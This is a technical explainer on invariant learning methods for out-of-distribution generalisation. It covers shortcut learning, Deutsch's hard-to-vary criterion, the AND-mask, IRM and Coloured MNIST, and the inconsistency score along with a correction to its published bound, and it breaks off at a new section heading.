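# Gradient agreement across environments: invariant learning and explanations that are hard to vary

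## Environments, shortcuts and explanations that are hard to vary

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning research that addresses the tendency of models to do well on data like their training data and badly on other data. The training set usually comes from several sources, such as several hospitals, and the aim is a model that relies on a relation between input and target that holds in all of them. One family of methods compares the training signals from each source and treats agreement among them as a sign of the relation worth learning. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) connected this idea to the physicist David Deutsch's principle about what makes an explanation good.

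### Training on pooled data

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The loss L(θ) measures how far the outputs lie from the correct targets, and a loss of zero means a perfect fit. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises a little. Training repeats a small operation, the gradient step, which moves every parameter a short way against its entry:

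θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Some later arguments also rely on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around a point.

An environment is a source or condition of data collection (a hospital, a camera, a book), and the data carry a label that says which one they came from. Each environment e has its own loss L_e, the average over its examples. With d environments, the pooled loss is the mean of these:

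L(θ) = (1/d) · (L_1(θ) + … + L_d(θ))

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the loss pooled across environments without using the environment labels. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, each ERM step follows the mean of the environments' gradients.

Parascandolo and colleagues use two second-hand books of chess puzzles to illustrate the problem. In one, red arrows on the diagrams show the solutions. In the other, the solutions are written in by hand. A reader can solve the puzzles by following the arrows in the first book and reading the notes in the second, or by learning to play chess. Either approach works on further puzzles from the same two books, but only chess helps with a third book that has no arrows or notes. Chess is the invariant mechanism, a relation between input and target that is the same in every environment.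 The arrows and notes are shortcuts, also called spurious features, which predict the target in training but may not hold in a new environment. The third book is out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) because it comes from an environment unlike any in training. The training data still contain a clue that the arrows are a shortcut, because someone who had only the handwritten book would never have learned to follow them.

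The usual test of a model misses this because it splits one dataset at random, so the test puzzles come from the same two books. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the problem with a plain three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to classify the pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. It scored very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once the positions changed.

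Their medical example shows how pooling data can create a shortcut. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's overall rate of pneumonia. If every scan from a hospital shows the same token, the token cannot separate the sick from the healthy within that hospital, and it becomes useful only when scans from different hospitals are pooled.

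More data does not by itself remove such patterns. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large real-world datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. No human would notice some of these, such as the traces that JPEG compression leaves in images, which are the main subject of *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). There is also no obvious part of a trained network to cut out. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning spreads through the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the relevant one. This is some reason to intervene during training, while the signals from the environments are still separate.

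### What Deutsch meant

Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that testability is not what separates science from myth. In the Greek myth of the seasons, winter comes because Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves every year while her daughter Persephone visits Hades in the underworld, under a marriage contract enforced by a magic seed. The myth is testable, because it implies that winter falls everywhere on Earth at once, and observing the seasons in Australia would have refuted it. But nothing about winter requires a contract, a seed or Demeter. Deutsch makes up a variant that fits the same observations, in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by cooling the caverns of Hades, which pushes their hot air up into the human world. A believer who learned that Australia has summer during the Greek winter could also rescue the original myth by saying that Demeter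 banishes warmth from her surroundings and that it has to go somewhere.

The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to the plane of its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and receives its rays more steeply. The details of this explanation are hard to change without losing the explanation itself. For example, the moon cannot replace the sun, because its position in the sky does not repeat once a year. If both hemispheres had turned out to have summer at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory. Deutsch defines a good explanation as one that is hard to vary "while still accounting for what it purports to account for".

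Deutsch connects this with reach, the ability of an explanation to solve problems beyond the ones it was created for. An ancient Greek astronomer who had never left the Mediterranean could have worked out from the tilt of the Earth's axis that the seasons are reversed far to the south. In machine learning terms, that is a correct out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) prediction. Deutsch then supposes that the astronomer dislikes the prediction and amends the theory so that the seasons follow the axis-tilt theory in the known world and come on the same dates as at home everywhere else. The amended theory agrees with all the astronomer's evidence, but it is no longer an explanation, since the Earth's axis cannot tilt for some countries only. The term "patchwork solution", from Parascandolo and colleagues, suits it well. It means a minimum of the pooled loss that joins separate strategies for separate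 environments, as in "follow the arrow if there is one, otherwise read the note".

Deutsch's principle applies less directly to a trained network than the shared phrase "hard to vary" suggests. Deutsch holds that theories are guesses and that we use experience to choose among them. He denies that anyone obtains theories by generalising from repeated experience. A network that adjusts its parameters to thousands of examples looks much like the process he rejects. Parascandolo and colleagues cite his phrase only as an intuitive description of their own principle.

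Applying the criterion also requires deciding what should be hard to vary. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, separates internal variability, how far a model can change inside while its predictions stay the same, from external variability, how far it must change to fit new data. If a good network had to have low internal variability in the literal sense, it would sit at a sharp minimum of the loss, where any shift in the parameters spoils the fit. But Elton mentions older work in which networks at flat minima generalised better, as well as more recent counterexamples, so sharpness is a poor candidate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats an explanation as a string of symbols open to small edits, and calls it hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of log(accuracy) minus complexity. That formula rewards simplicity,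 which Deutsch expressly rejects as the test: "Demeter did it" is very simple but very easy to vary.

Parascandolo and colleagues interpret "hard to vary" by comparing environments. Roughly, a parameter change that makes no difference in one environment should make none in the others, and their inconsistency score measures how badly a solution fails this test. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is one of several, and they lead to different measures. Deutsch's argument about myths therefore gives little support to the method, and the evidence for the method has to come from what happens in training.

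### Why ordinary training can miss the mechanism

Parascandolo and colleagues give three reasons why ERM may fail to learn a mechanism even when the data contain it. The simplest is that training stops once the loss is low enough, and shortcuts may lower it that far before the network has learned the mechanism. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast the network learns each pattern, which its design can influence. For example, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Starting from a model that has already learned strong features on a large dataset can help in the same way.

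A proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) supports the point about timing. It concerns a two-layer network whose inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on the product of the first two entries, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry equals the label in most examples. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it uses that entry to classify most examples with a comfortable margin, learning slows and its use of the product stays suppressed. After roughly as much training as it would have needed to learn the product without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the third entry matches the label and zero on the rest.

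The theorem covers an extreme case in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the strings grow longer. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the product but retains the shortcut. Their data come from a single source, so the result supports the diagnosis but doesn't show whether comparing environments would fix the problem.

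Training computes each example's gradient as though that example were the whole dataset, and examples interact only through the rule that combines their gradients. In a dataset of one, everything looks relevant. A red arrow and a pinned knight are equally good reasons for a move if there is only one puzzle to explain. When a new example arrives, training adds one more vector to the sum. Parascandolo and colleagues contrast this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that models how all the data points relate to each other and must recompute its whole solution when a point arrives.

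Gradients from different environments are nearly always combined by taking their arithmetic mean, which helps reduce the average loss quickly. A gradient step amounts to fitting a bowl-shaped upper bound to the pooled loss at the current point and moving to the minimum of that bound. This procedure is greedy because it reduces the average loss whether the improvement comes from all environments or from one. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest that giving up some of that speed for invariance can be worthwhile.

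### Keeping either pattern, or only the shared one

Suppose a model has two parameters, one for its reliance on arrows and one for its reliance on handwritten notes. A gradient step moves against the gradient, so the gradients here have their signs reversed, and a positive entry means that the step raises the parameter. The gradient is (1, 0) for the book with arrows and (0, 1) for the book with notes. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and a step along it increases both kinds of reliance, although each has support in only one book. Parascandolo and colleagues liken averaging to a logical OR, because a pattern enters the update if any environment supports it.

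A logical AND would admit a pattern only if all of them do. One way to get this is to replace the arithmetic mean of each entry by the geometric mean, the root of the product. A sum is large if any of its terms is large, while a product of gradients vanishes as soon as one factor is zero. Now give the model a third parameter, for actual chess, on which both books supply a weak entry of 0.2, again with the sign reversed:

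| | Arrows | Notes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient from the first book | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reversed gradient from the second book | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic mean (OR) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Geometric mean (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only chess grows under the geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean, each shortcut grows two and a half times as fast as chess, so the loss may well be low before chess has grown much.

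Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a loss landscape that has two parameters and one observation from each of two environments. The pooled loss has two minima, at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.8), both with zero loss. From the same starting points, training on either observation alone can reach the first minimum but never the second, which exists only when the losses are averaged. At (0.5, 0.5), close to the second minimum, the two environments' gradients are perpendicular, and the pooled gradient still leads toward that minimum. The averaged landscape alone is not enough to tell the two minima apart.

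A strict AND stops all movement on a parameter if its gradient is zero in even one environment. If one of the books contained no castling puzzles, a model trained this way would never learn to castle. The geometric mean is also undefined when two gradients have opposite signs. Parascandolo and colleagues' practical algorithm, the AND-mask, avoids both problems by counting gradient signs and allowing some disagreement.

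Chess survives in the table because the numbers were chosen to give that result. If the same person had drawn red arrows in both books, the gradients would have agreed about arrows too, and more strongly than about chess. Two books that really do teach chess, but through different positions, might give gradients for it that differ in size or even in sign. Gradient agreement, the degree to which the environments' gradients point the same way, is easy to compute. It is harder to tell whether agreement between environments identifies the mechanism. Methods that build on gradient agreement need an answer to this, as do related methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which one classifier is best in every environment.

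## Coloured digits: invariant risk minimisation

Causal statistics gives one reason to expect that agreement between environments identifies the mechanism. A target's relation to its direct causes tends to survive changes elsewhere in the system, while other correlations often shift. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) built a statistical test on this difference. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks, whose inputs may be thousands of pixels instead of a short list of meaningful variables.

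### Testing subsets of variables

Peters and colleagues use structural equation models, in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus random noise. An intervention replaces some of the equations, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value. If an experimenter intervenes only on variables other than the target Y, the equation for Y and its noise stay the same, so Y has the same distribution as before for any given values of its direct causes.

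Other sets of predictors generally lack this property. If a set omits a direct cause of Y, intervening on that cause can change Y without changing any of the predictors. If it includes an effect of Y, intervening on that effect can break its dependence on Y.

Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, uses this reasoning in reverse. The analyst regresses Y on each subset of the variables and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (what the regression leaves unexplained) are the same in every environment. The estimated causes are the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

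In one of their examples, from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the interventional data than in the observational data, so the empty subset, which uses no predictors, fails the test. Once the analyst takes the activity of another gene, YPL273W, into account, the two conditions no longer differ significantly, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes. YPL273W then counts as a cause unless some subset without it also passes.

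If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, the set of true direct causes passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection contains only direct causes. However, the method can miss some of them. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the method identifies no causes. More environments or stronger interventions rule out more subsets. In linear models with Gaussian noise, a separate intervention on every variable other than Y is enough to recover all the direct causes, apart from special cases such as fixing a variable at its usual mean.

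This approach does not carry over to images. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, and even a search limited to subsets of at most s of p variables takes on the order of p^s tests. Pixels are also probably the wrong variables to test, which faster computers would not change. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causation presumably holds between the real-world things that a camera captures, not between pixels. A model that learns from images therefore has to construct suitable variables before anyone can ask which of them are causes.

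### A cause, a target and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the problem with three variables, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the task is to predict Y by least squares. The coefficients depend on which variables the regression uses:

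| Predictors | Coefficients | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The regression on X1 alone is the only one with the same coefficient in both environments. X2 predicts Y very well because it is Y plus a little noise, but its best weight depends on how noisy Y itself is.

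With equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM gives X1 a weight of 1/16 and X2 a weight of 15/16. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other. The causal rule, which predicts that Y equals X1, has errors of 10 and 20, so it is the worse choice on training performance alone. But if a new environment fixes X2 at one million, ERM predicts about 937,500 whatever Y is, while the causal rule does as well as before.

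Several existing methods also fail on this example. Minimising the loss in the worst environment instead of the average leaves X2 with its large weight, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the result is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Methods that look for features with the same distribution everywhere would reject X1, whose variance changes. Invariant causal prediction also has trouble, because it requires residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, and the noise in Y differs between them.

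### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" covers regression here too.) The representation elicits an invariant predictor if one and the same w is optimal in every environment. In symbols, for every environment e,

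w ∈ argmin over w̄ of L_e(w̄ ∘ Φ)

where w̄ ∘ Φ means that w̄ acts on the output of Φ. For squared error, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this means that the average of Y given the features is the same in all environments, wherever their feature values overlap. The amount of noise around that average may differ. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to the discovery that a falling apple and the planets obey the same law, which gives grounds for expecting the law to hold more widely. Deutsch's notion of reach is similar.

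Invariance alone is not enough. If Y has the same average everywhere, a representation that discards all the information in the input also satisfies the definition. IRM therefore asks for a low loss as well:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e L_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of L_e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every e

This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for one candidate representation requires finding the best classifier in each environment, which is itself a training problem. Repeating that at every step takes too much computation for a neural network.

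Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in a linear setting, if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, invariance across them extends to all the environments that the model allows. With d input variables and a representation that keeps r independent features, this takes more than d − r + d/r environments, which is more than seven for ten inputs and five features. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) both later proved that IRM can fail.

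Their simulations were more encouraging than the theorem. They extended the three-variable example to ten causes and ten effects, and some versions had hidden common causes or inputs that mixed causes and effects. With only three training environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. In most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the true causes.

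### From the constraint to a penalty

The practical form of IRM, called IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty that is zero when w is optimal in an environment. For least squares with a linear classifier, the optimum w_e has an explicit formula, but the squared distance between w and w_e is a poor penalty, as the three-variable example shows. Let the features be X1 and cX2, where the number c scales X2 in the representation, and let w = (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. The correct value is c = 0. When c is small but nonzero, the optimal classifier has a weight proportional to 1/c on the second feature. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches zero, and training would push c away from zero.

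Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by measuring how badly w violates the equation that defines the optimum:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

In the example this equals c²σ⁴, a smooth function of c with its minimum at c = 0. The expression between the bars is half the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to w, and it is zero exactly when w is optimal.

There is still a loophole. If training halves all the features and doubles w, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter of its value. By shrinking the features further, training could make the penalty as small as it liked without changing the predictor. Fixing w in advance closes the loophole and costs nothing, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that for linear predictors w can be a single number, fixed at 1. The representation Φ then becomes the whole predictor, and w merely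 multiplies its output. The IRMv1 objective is

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw L_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The penalty weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and with λ = 0 the objective is simply that of ERM.

The derivative measures how the loss in environment e would change if all the model's outputs grew slightly by the same factor. A positive value means the outputs are too large for that environment, and a negative value means they are too small. In classification, the outputs are scores whose size reflects the model's confidence, so the penalty detects a model that is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another.

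The three-variable example shows how much this one number per environment can reveal. Let b be the weight on X2 and a the sum of the weights on X1 and X2. Half the derivative is then

σ² · [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

For the ERM solution, this expression equals +0.29 when σ² = 10 and −0.29 when σ² = 20. The two values cancel in the pooled loss, so ordinary training can stop there, but their squares do not cancel. The expression is zero in both environments only if the bracket and b² are both zero. Then b = 0 and a is 0 or 1, so the model either always predicts zero or follows the causal rule. The causal rule has half the loss of always predicting zero, so a sufficiently large λ favours it.

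The ERM solution has a total loss of about 1.9 and squared derivatives that sum to about 0.69, while the causal rule has a total loss of 30 and no penalty. The causal rule therefore has the lower objective value only when λ exceeds about 41. A modest penalty can have little effect on a shortcut that is very useful in training and nearly the same in each environment.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a variant of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. Even a model that recognised every digit could therefore predict the final label from the digit alone only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured the digits, using red for label 1 and green for label 0, with some exceptions. Colour matched the final label in 80 per cent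 of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

The label noise matters because it makes colour a better predictor than shape in training. Without it, a network could reach perfect accuracy in every environment by reading the digit, and Arjovsky and colleagues themselves regard ERM as a reasonable principle when a perfect invariant predictor exists. With the noise, any method that simply minimises training error has an incentive to use colour. They trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method and obtained these average accuracies, in per cent:

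| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did much worse than guessing once the relation between colour and label reversed. IRMv1's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. A colour rule that is right 85 per cent of the time on average is overconfident in the 80 per cent environment and underconfident in the 90 per cent one, and IRMv1 penalises this kind of mismatch.

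The model's test accuracy was still six points below that of the network that never saw colour, and it varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.4. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the model's output. The curves for the different environments were closer together than under ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that small differences were hard to estimate there because there were few examples.

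Coloured MNIST is a favourable case for IRM. The training environments differ only in how strongly colour predicts the label, and the experimenters know which environment each example comes from. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve this task equally well, because the digits and label proportions are the same in every environment. The experiment shows that IRMv1 can suppress a shortcut that predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, but it is weaker evidence that IRM is the right way to do so in general.

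### Training IRM in practice

Users of IRMv1 often need a very large penalty weight. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for the linear example multiplies the prediction error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty at full strength, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000. For Coloured MNIST, *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a weight of about 91,257, with 190 annealing iterations, 501 epochs and batches of 25,000 images. Annealing means starting training with a weak penalty and applying the full weight later.

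The delay may help because a model that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, and a new network may start close to that point. A very large penalty from the first step could keep it there, whereas a period of nearly ordinary training lets it learn some useful features first. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

A derivative estimated from a small batch is noisy, so its square is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues correct for this by multiplying derivatives computed on two separate batches from the same environment.

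A low IRMv1 penalty in training does not guarantee good test performance, because the penalty can overfit like any other training quantity. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), several methods reached similar penalties on the Coloured MNIST training environments but differed noticeably in the test. The final penalty is therefore a poor guide to which model to keep.

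The opposite risk is that the penalty removes too much. Wang and colleagues call this over-invariance and illustrate it with artificial data in which eight input features all have a stable relation to the label. Networks trained with IRMv1 responded strongly to some of these features and weakly to others. If the neglected features matter more in a new environment, accuracy will suffer there. The simulation covers only IRMv1 and another penalty method, V-REx, so ordinary training might have been selective too.

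Some of the best recent results for IRMv1 come from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained language encoder and trained only a linear layer on top, so ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same parameters. They created three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets. For one kind, they inserted a word throughout the text that matched the label in 70 per cent of cases in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. This association was reversed in the test. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points.

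On new data from the training environments, however, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. A complete reversal of the shortcut is also the kind of test in which discarding it helps most. Grunenwald and colleagues report penalty weights of 10 to 100, far below those for Coloured MNIST, so a weight that works on one problem is a poor guide to the right weight for another. They also found that the weight needs careful adjustment when the shortcut carries real meaning, as actors' names do. They interpret earlier work on text as showing that invariant learning helps most when researchers design the environments to expose a known bias, and less when the environments are natural divisions of the data, such as genres.

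### Where the optimum lies and which way the gradient points

The AND-mask checks whether the gradients for a parameter have the same sign across environments at the current point in training, whereas IRM checks whether the environments have the same optimum.

A model that predicts Y from X2 alone shows the difference. Its best weight is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. If the weight starts at zero, gradient descent in either environment increases it until it reaches 0.952, so a rule based on signs allows every step. The signs differ only between 0.952 and 0.976, when the model already relies heavily on the shortcut. The IRMv1 penalty, by contrast, is positive at every weight except zero, because no other weight is optimal in both environments. The same is true of colour in Coloured MNIST if a single weight represents it.

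*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives a formula for the general case of one feature with weight β. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

−c_e β + q_e β² = β · (q_e β − c_e)

where c_e and q_e are numbers that depend on the environment. The bracket is the ordinary gradient with respect to β, and it is zero at the environment's own optimum, c_e/q_e. The additional factor β makes the penalty very weak while the weight is small. IRMv1 therefore does little to stop a shortcut from entering the model at first and acts mainly once the model has begun to use it, whereas the AND-mask can block an update from the first step.

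IRM fails to penalise some shortcuts that a sign rule would block. In the chess books of Parascandolo and colleagues, a model that follows the arrows or the notes, whichever it finds, makes no mistakes in either book. Its output is therefore optimal in both, so it satisfies the definition of an invariant predictor and has a penalty of zero. A sign rule that requires the gradients from both books to have the same sign would have kept the model from learning either shortcut. Once the model has learned both, the books distinguish this solution from real chess only by how each book's loss changes when the parameters move away from it.

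## Measuring whether environments agree about a minimum

Parascandolo and colleagues defined a number called the inconsistency score to compare how the loss in each environment changes when the parameters move away from a minimum.

### The inconsistency score

Let θ* be a point where training on the pooled data has converged, and let ε be a small tolerance. For each environment e, the region N_e contains every parameter setting that can be reached from θ* by a continuous path along which the loss in e stays within ε of L_e(θ*). Every point in N_e therefore fits e about as well as θ* does. The path requirement excludes distant solutions that have the same loss but are unrelated to this minimum.

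The next step is to take a second environment e′ and find the point in N_e where its loss is furthest from L_e(θ*). The inconsistency score is the largest such difference over all pairs of environments:

I^ε(θ*) = max over (e, e′) of [ max over θ in N_e of |L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ*)| ]

A low score means that parameter changes with no effect in one environment have little effect in the others. The order of each pair matters, because a change that is harmless in A may greatly increase the loss in B, even if every change that is harmless in B is also harmless in A. This formula is from the conference version of the paper; the preprint subtracts L_e(θ) instead of L_e(θ*), which changes the result by at most ε.

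The score describes one minimum. Invariant Learning Consistency (ILC) describes a whole training procedure 𝒜. It is the average score of the minima that the procedure reaches from random starting points θ₀, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

ILC(𝒜) = −E over θ₀ of [ I^ε(𝒜_∞(θ₀)) ]

Here 𝒜_∞(θ₀) is the point to which training from θ₀ converges. Suppose a network has a consistent minimum with a score of 0.01 and a patchwork minimum with a score of 2. If ordinary training ends in the patchwork minimum from 70 per cent of starting points, its ILC is about −1.4. A procedure that ends in the patchwork minimum from only 10 per cent of starting points has an ILC of about −0.2. Parascandolo and colleagues point out that a different network design can also improve ILC, since it changes which minima exist.

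Computing the score exactly is impractical for a large network because it requires finding the worst point of a region with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. The definition is mainly useful for small examples and for approximations near a minimum.

### A staircase in two halves

Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the score with a network of two neurons that takes a single number x between 0 and 1:

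f(x) = θ₅ · σ(θ₁x + θ₂) + θ₆ · σ(θ₃x + θ₄)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so each neuron can produce one step. The target is a staircase that is 0 up to x = 0.4, climbs to 1 at x = 0.5, stays there until x = 0.7, and climbs to 2 at x = 0.8. Environment A contains the points with x below 0.5, and environment B contains the rest.

The parameters θ* = (100, −45, 100, −75, 1, 1) put one step at x = 0.45 and the other at x = 0.75. (The paper's text gives θ₂ as −50, but its plot uses −45, which centres the first step on the slope.) The mean squared error is about 0.003 in each environment, so the pooled loss does not indicate a problem.

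Changing θ₆, the height of the second step, from 1 to −0.5 leaves the loss in environment A practically unchanged, because the second neuron's output there never exceeds about 10⁻¹¹. In environment B, the staircase now goes down where it should go up, and the error rises to about 1.06. The inconsistency score is therefore at least about 1 (the appendix says "at most", evidently by mistake). The score is in fact far larger, because even setting θ₆ to a billion would change the error in A by less than 0.0001, while the error in B would be enormous.

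Parascandolo and colleagues want this result, because they would not expect a function assembled from separate steps to work outside the range of the data. But the score cannot distinguish a shortcut that works in one environment from a real part of the mechanism that can be tested in only one environment. In this example, the target is the same function of x in both environments, and the network fits it in both. The score is high because the environments cover different inputs, so the data in A contain no information about the second step. A chess book without castling puzzles would produce a high score for the same reason, even for a model that had learned the real rules.

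It also depends on how the network stores the function. If a single parameter set the height of both steps, the network could still compute the same staircase, but changing that parameter would spoil the fit in both environments.

### Two bowls with the same lowest point

Near a smooth minimum, the loss looks like a bowl, and the Hessian describes its shape. Parascandolo and colleagues analyse the case of two environments that both have zero loss at θ*, with diagonal Hessians, so that each parameter has its own curvature and the parameters do not interact. They cite evidence that the diagonal entries dominate the Hessian of a neural network at the end of training. If we measure the parameters from θ*, the loss in environment A is

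L_A(θ) = ½ · (λ₁^A θ₁² + … + λ_n^A θ_n²)

where λ_i^A is the curvature for parameter i, and the loss in B has the same form.

Suppose the curvatures along the first and second parameters are (0.05, 1) in A and (1, 0.05) in B, so each bowl is shallow where the other is steep. Moving the first parameter by √(40ε) raises the loss in A by ½ · 0.05 · 40ε = ε, the most that the tolerance allows. The same move raises the loss in B by ½ · 1 · 40ε = 20ε. No other permitted move raises the loss by more, so the score is 20ε. In general, the score is ε times the largest ratio between the two environments' curvatures along any one parameter.

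The pooled loss contains no trace of this conflict, because its Hessian is the arithmetic mean of the two. The geometric mean behaves differently:

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature in A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Curvature in B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.276 |
| Geometric mean | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.05 |

The determinant of a diagonal matrix is the product of its entries. If both environments had curvatures of 0.525 for both parameters, the pooled loss would be exactly the same, but the score would be ε instead of 20ε. The geometric mean would then equal the arithmetic mean. A gap between the two means is therefore a sign of inconsistency, and Parascandolo and colleagues use it to bound the score. (For Hessians that are not diagonal, they use a generalisation called the Karcher mean.)

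### The constant in the bound

The published bound is

I^ε(θ*) ≤ 2ε · (det H_arith / det H_geom)²

where H_arith and H_geom are the arithmetic and geometric means of the two Hessians. In the example with two parameters, the right-hand side is about 61ε, safely above the true value of 20ε.

With only one parameter, however, the bound can fail. If the curvature is 1 in A and 20 in B, the score is again 20ε. The arithmetic mean is 10.5 and the geometric mean is √20, or about 4.47, so the squared ratio is about 5.5 and the bound gives about 11ε, which is less than the score. With one parameter, the bound fails whenever the curvatures differ by a factor of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

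The error is in the last lines of the proof. The earlier steps correctly show that the score is at most

ε · max over i of (λ_i^A + λ_i^B)² / (λ_i^A λ_i^B)

The fraction is four times the squared ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean for that parameter. The proof then takes the square root of the whole expression but leaves ε unchanged, so the final result has a factor of 2 where these steps support 4. With 4ε, the bound in the one-parameter example becomes about 22ε, just above the true value. No smaller constant always works, because the score approaches 4ε times the squared ratio as the two curvatures move further apart. Parascandolo and colleagues check their bound for identical Hessians and for a curvature of zero in one environment, but neither check reveals the mistake.

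The qualitative point still holds after the correction, but the bound is a poor estimate for large models even with the right constant. The score depends only on the parameter with the largest disagreement, whereas the determinants in the bound multiply the disagreements of all the parameters. If a model has a thousand parameters and each one's curvature differs by a factor of two between environments, the score is 2ε and the corrected bound is more than 10⁵¹ε.

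### From curvatures to gradients

The Hessian analysis is meant to justify combining the environments' gradients with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean. In the two-bowl example, the gradient for a parameter is its curvature times its distance from the minimum, so taking the geometric mean of the two gradients has the same effect as taking the geometric mean of the two curvatures. Each step then multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.224η instead of 1 − 0.525η, where η is the learning rate. Training therefore moves less than half as fast along directions where the two curvatures differ, and at the same speed as before where they are equal.

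But slower training does not make this minimum more consistent. The example has only one minimum, and both ways of combining gradients eventually reach it, so the score is the same. The benefit has to come from landscapes with several minima, where slower progress towards an inconsistent minimum might let training find another first. The quadratic analysis cannot show whether that happens.

The analysis justifies comparing the sizes of the gradients, but not a rule that uses only their signs. Both curvatures for each parameter are positive, so the gradients from A and B have the same sign everywhere except at the minimum, where they are zero. The AND-mask ignores size, so it would change nothing here, even though the score is 20ε.

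### Environments with different losses

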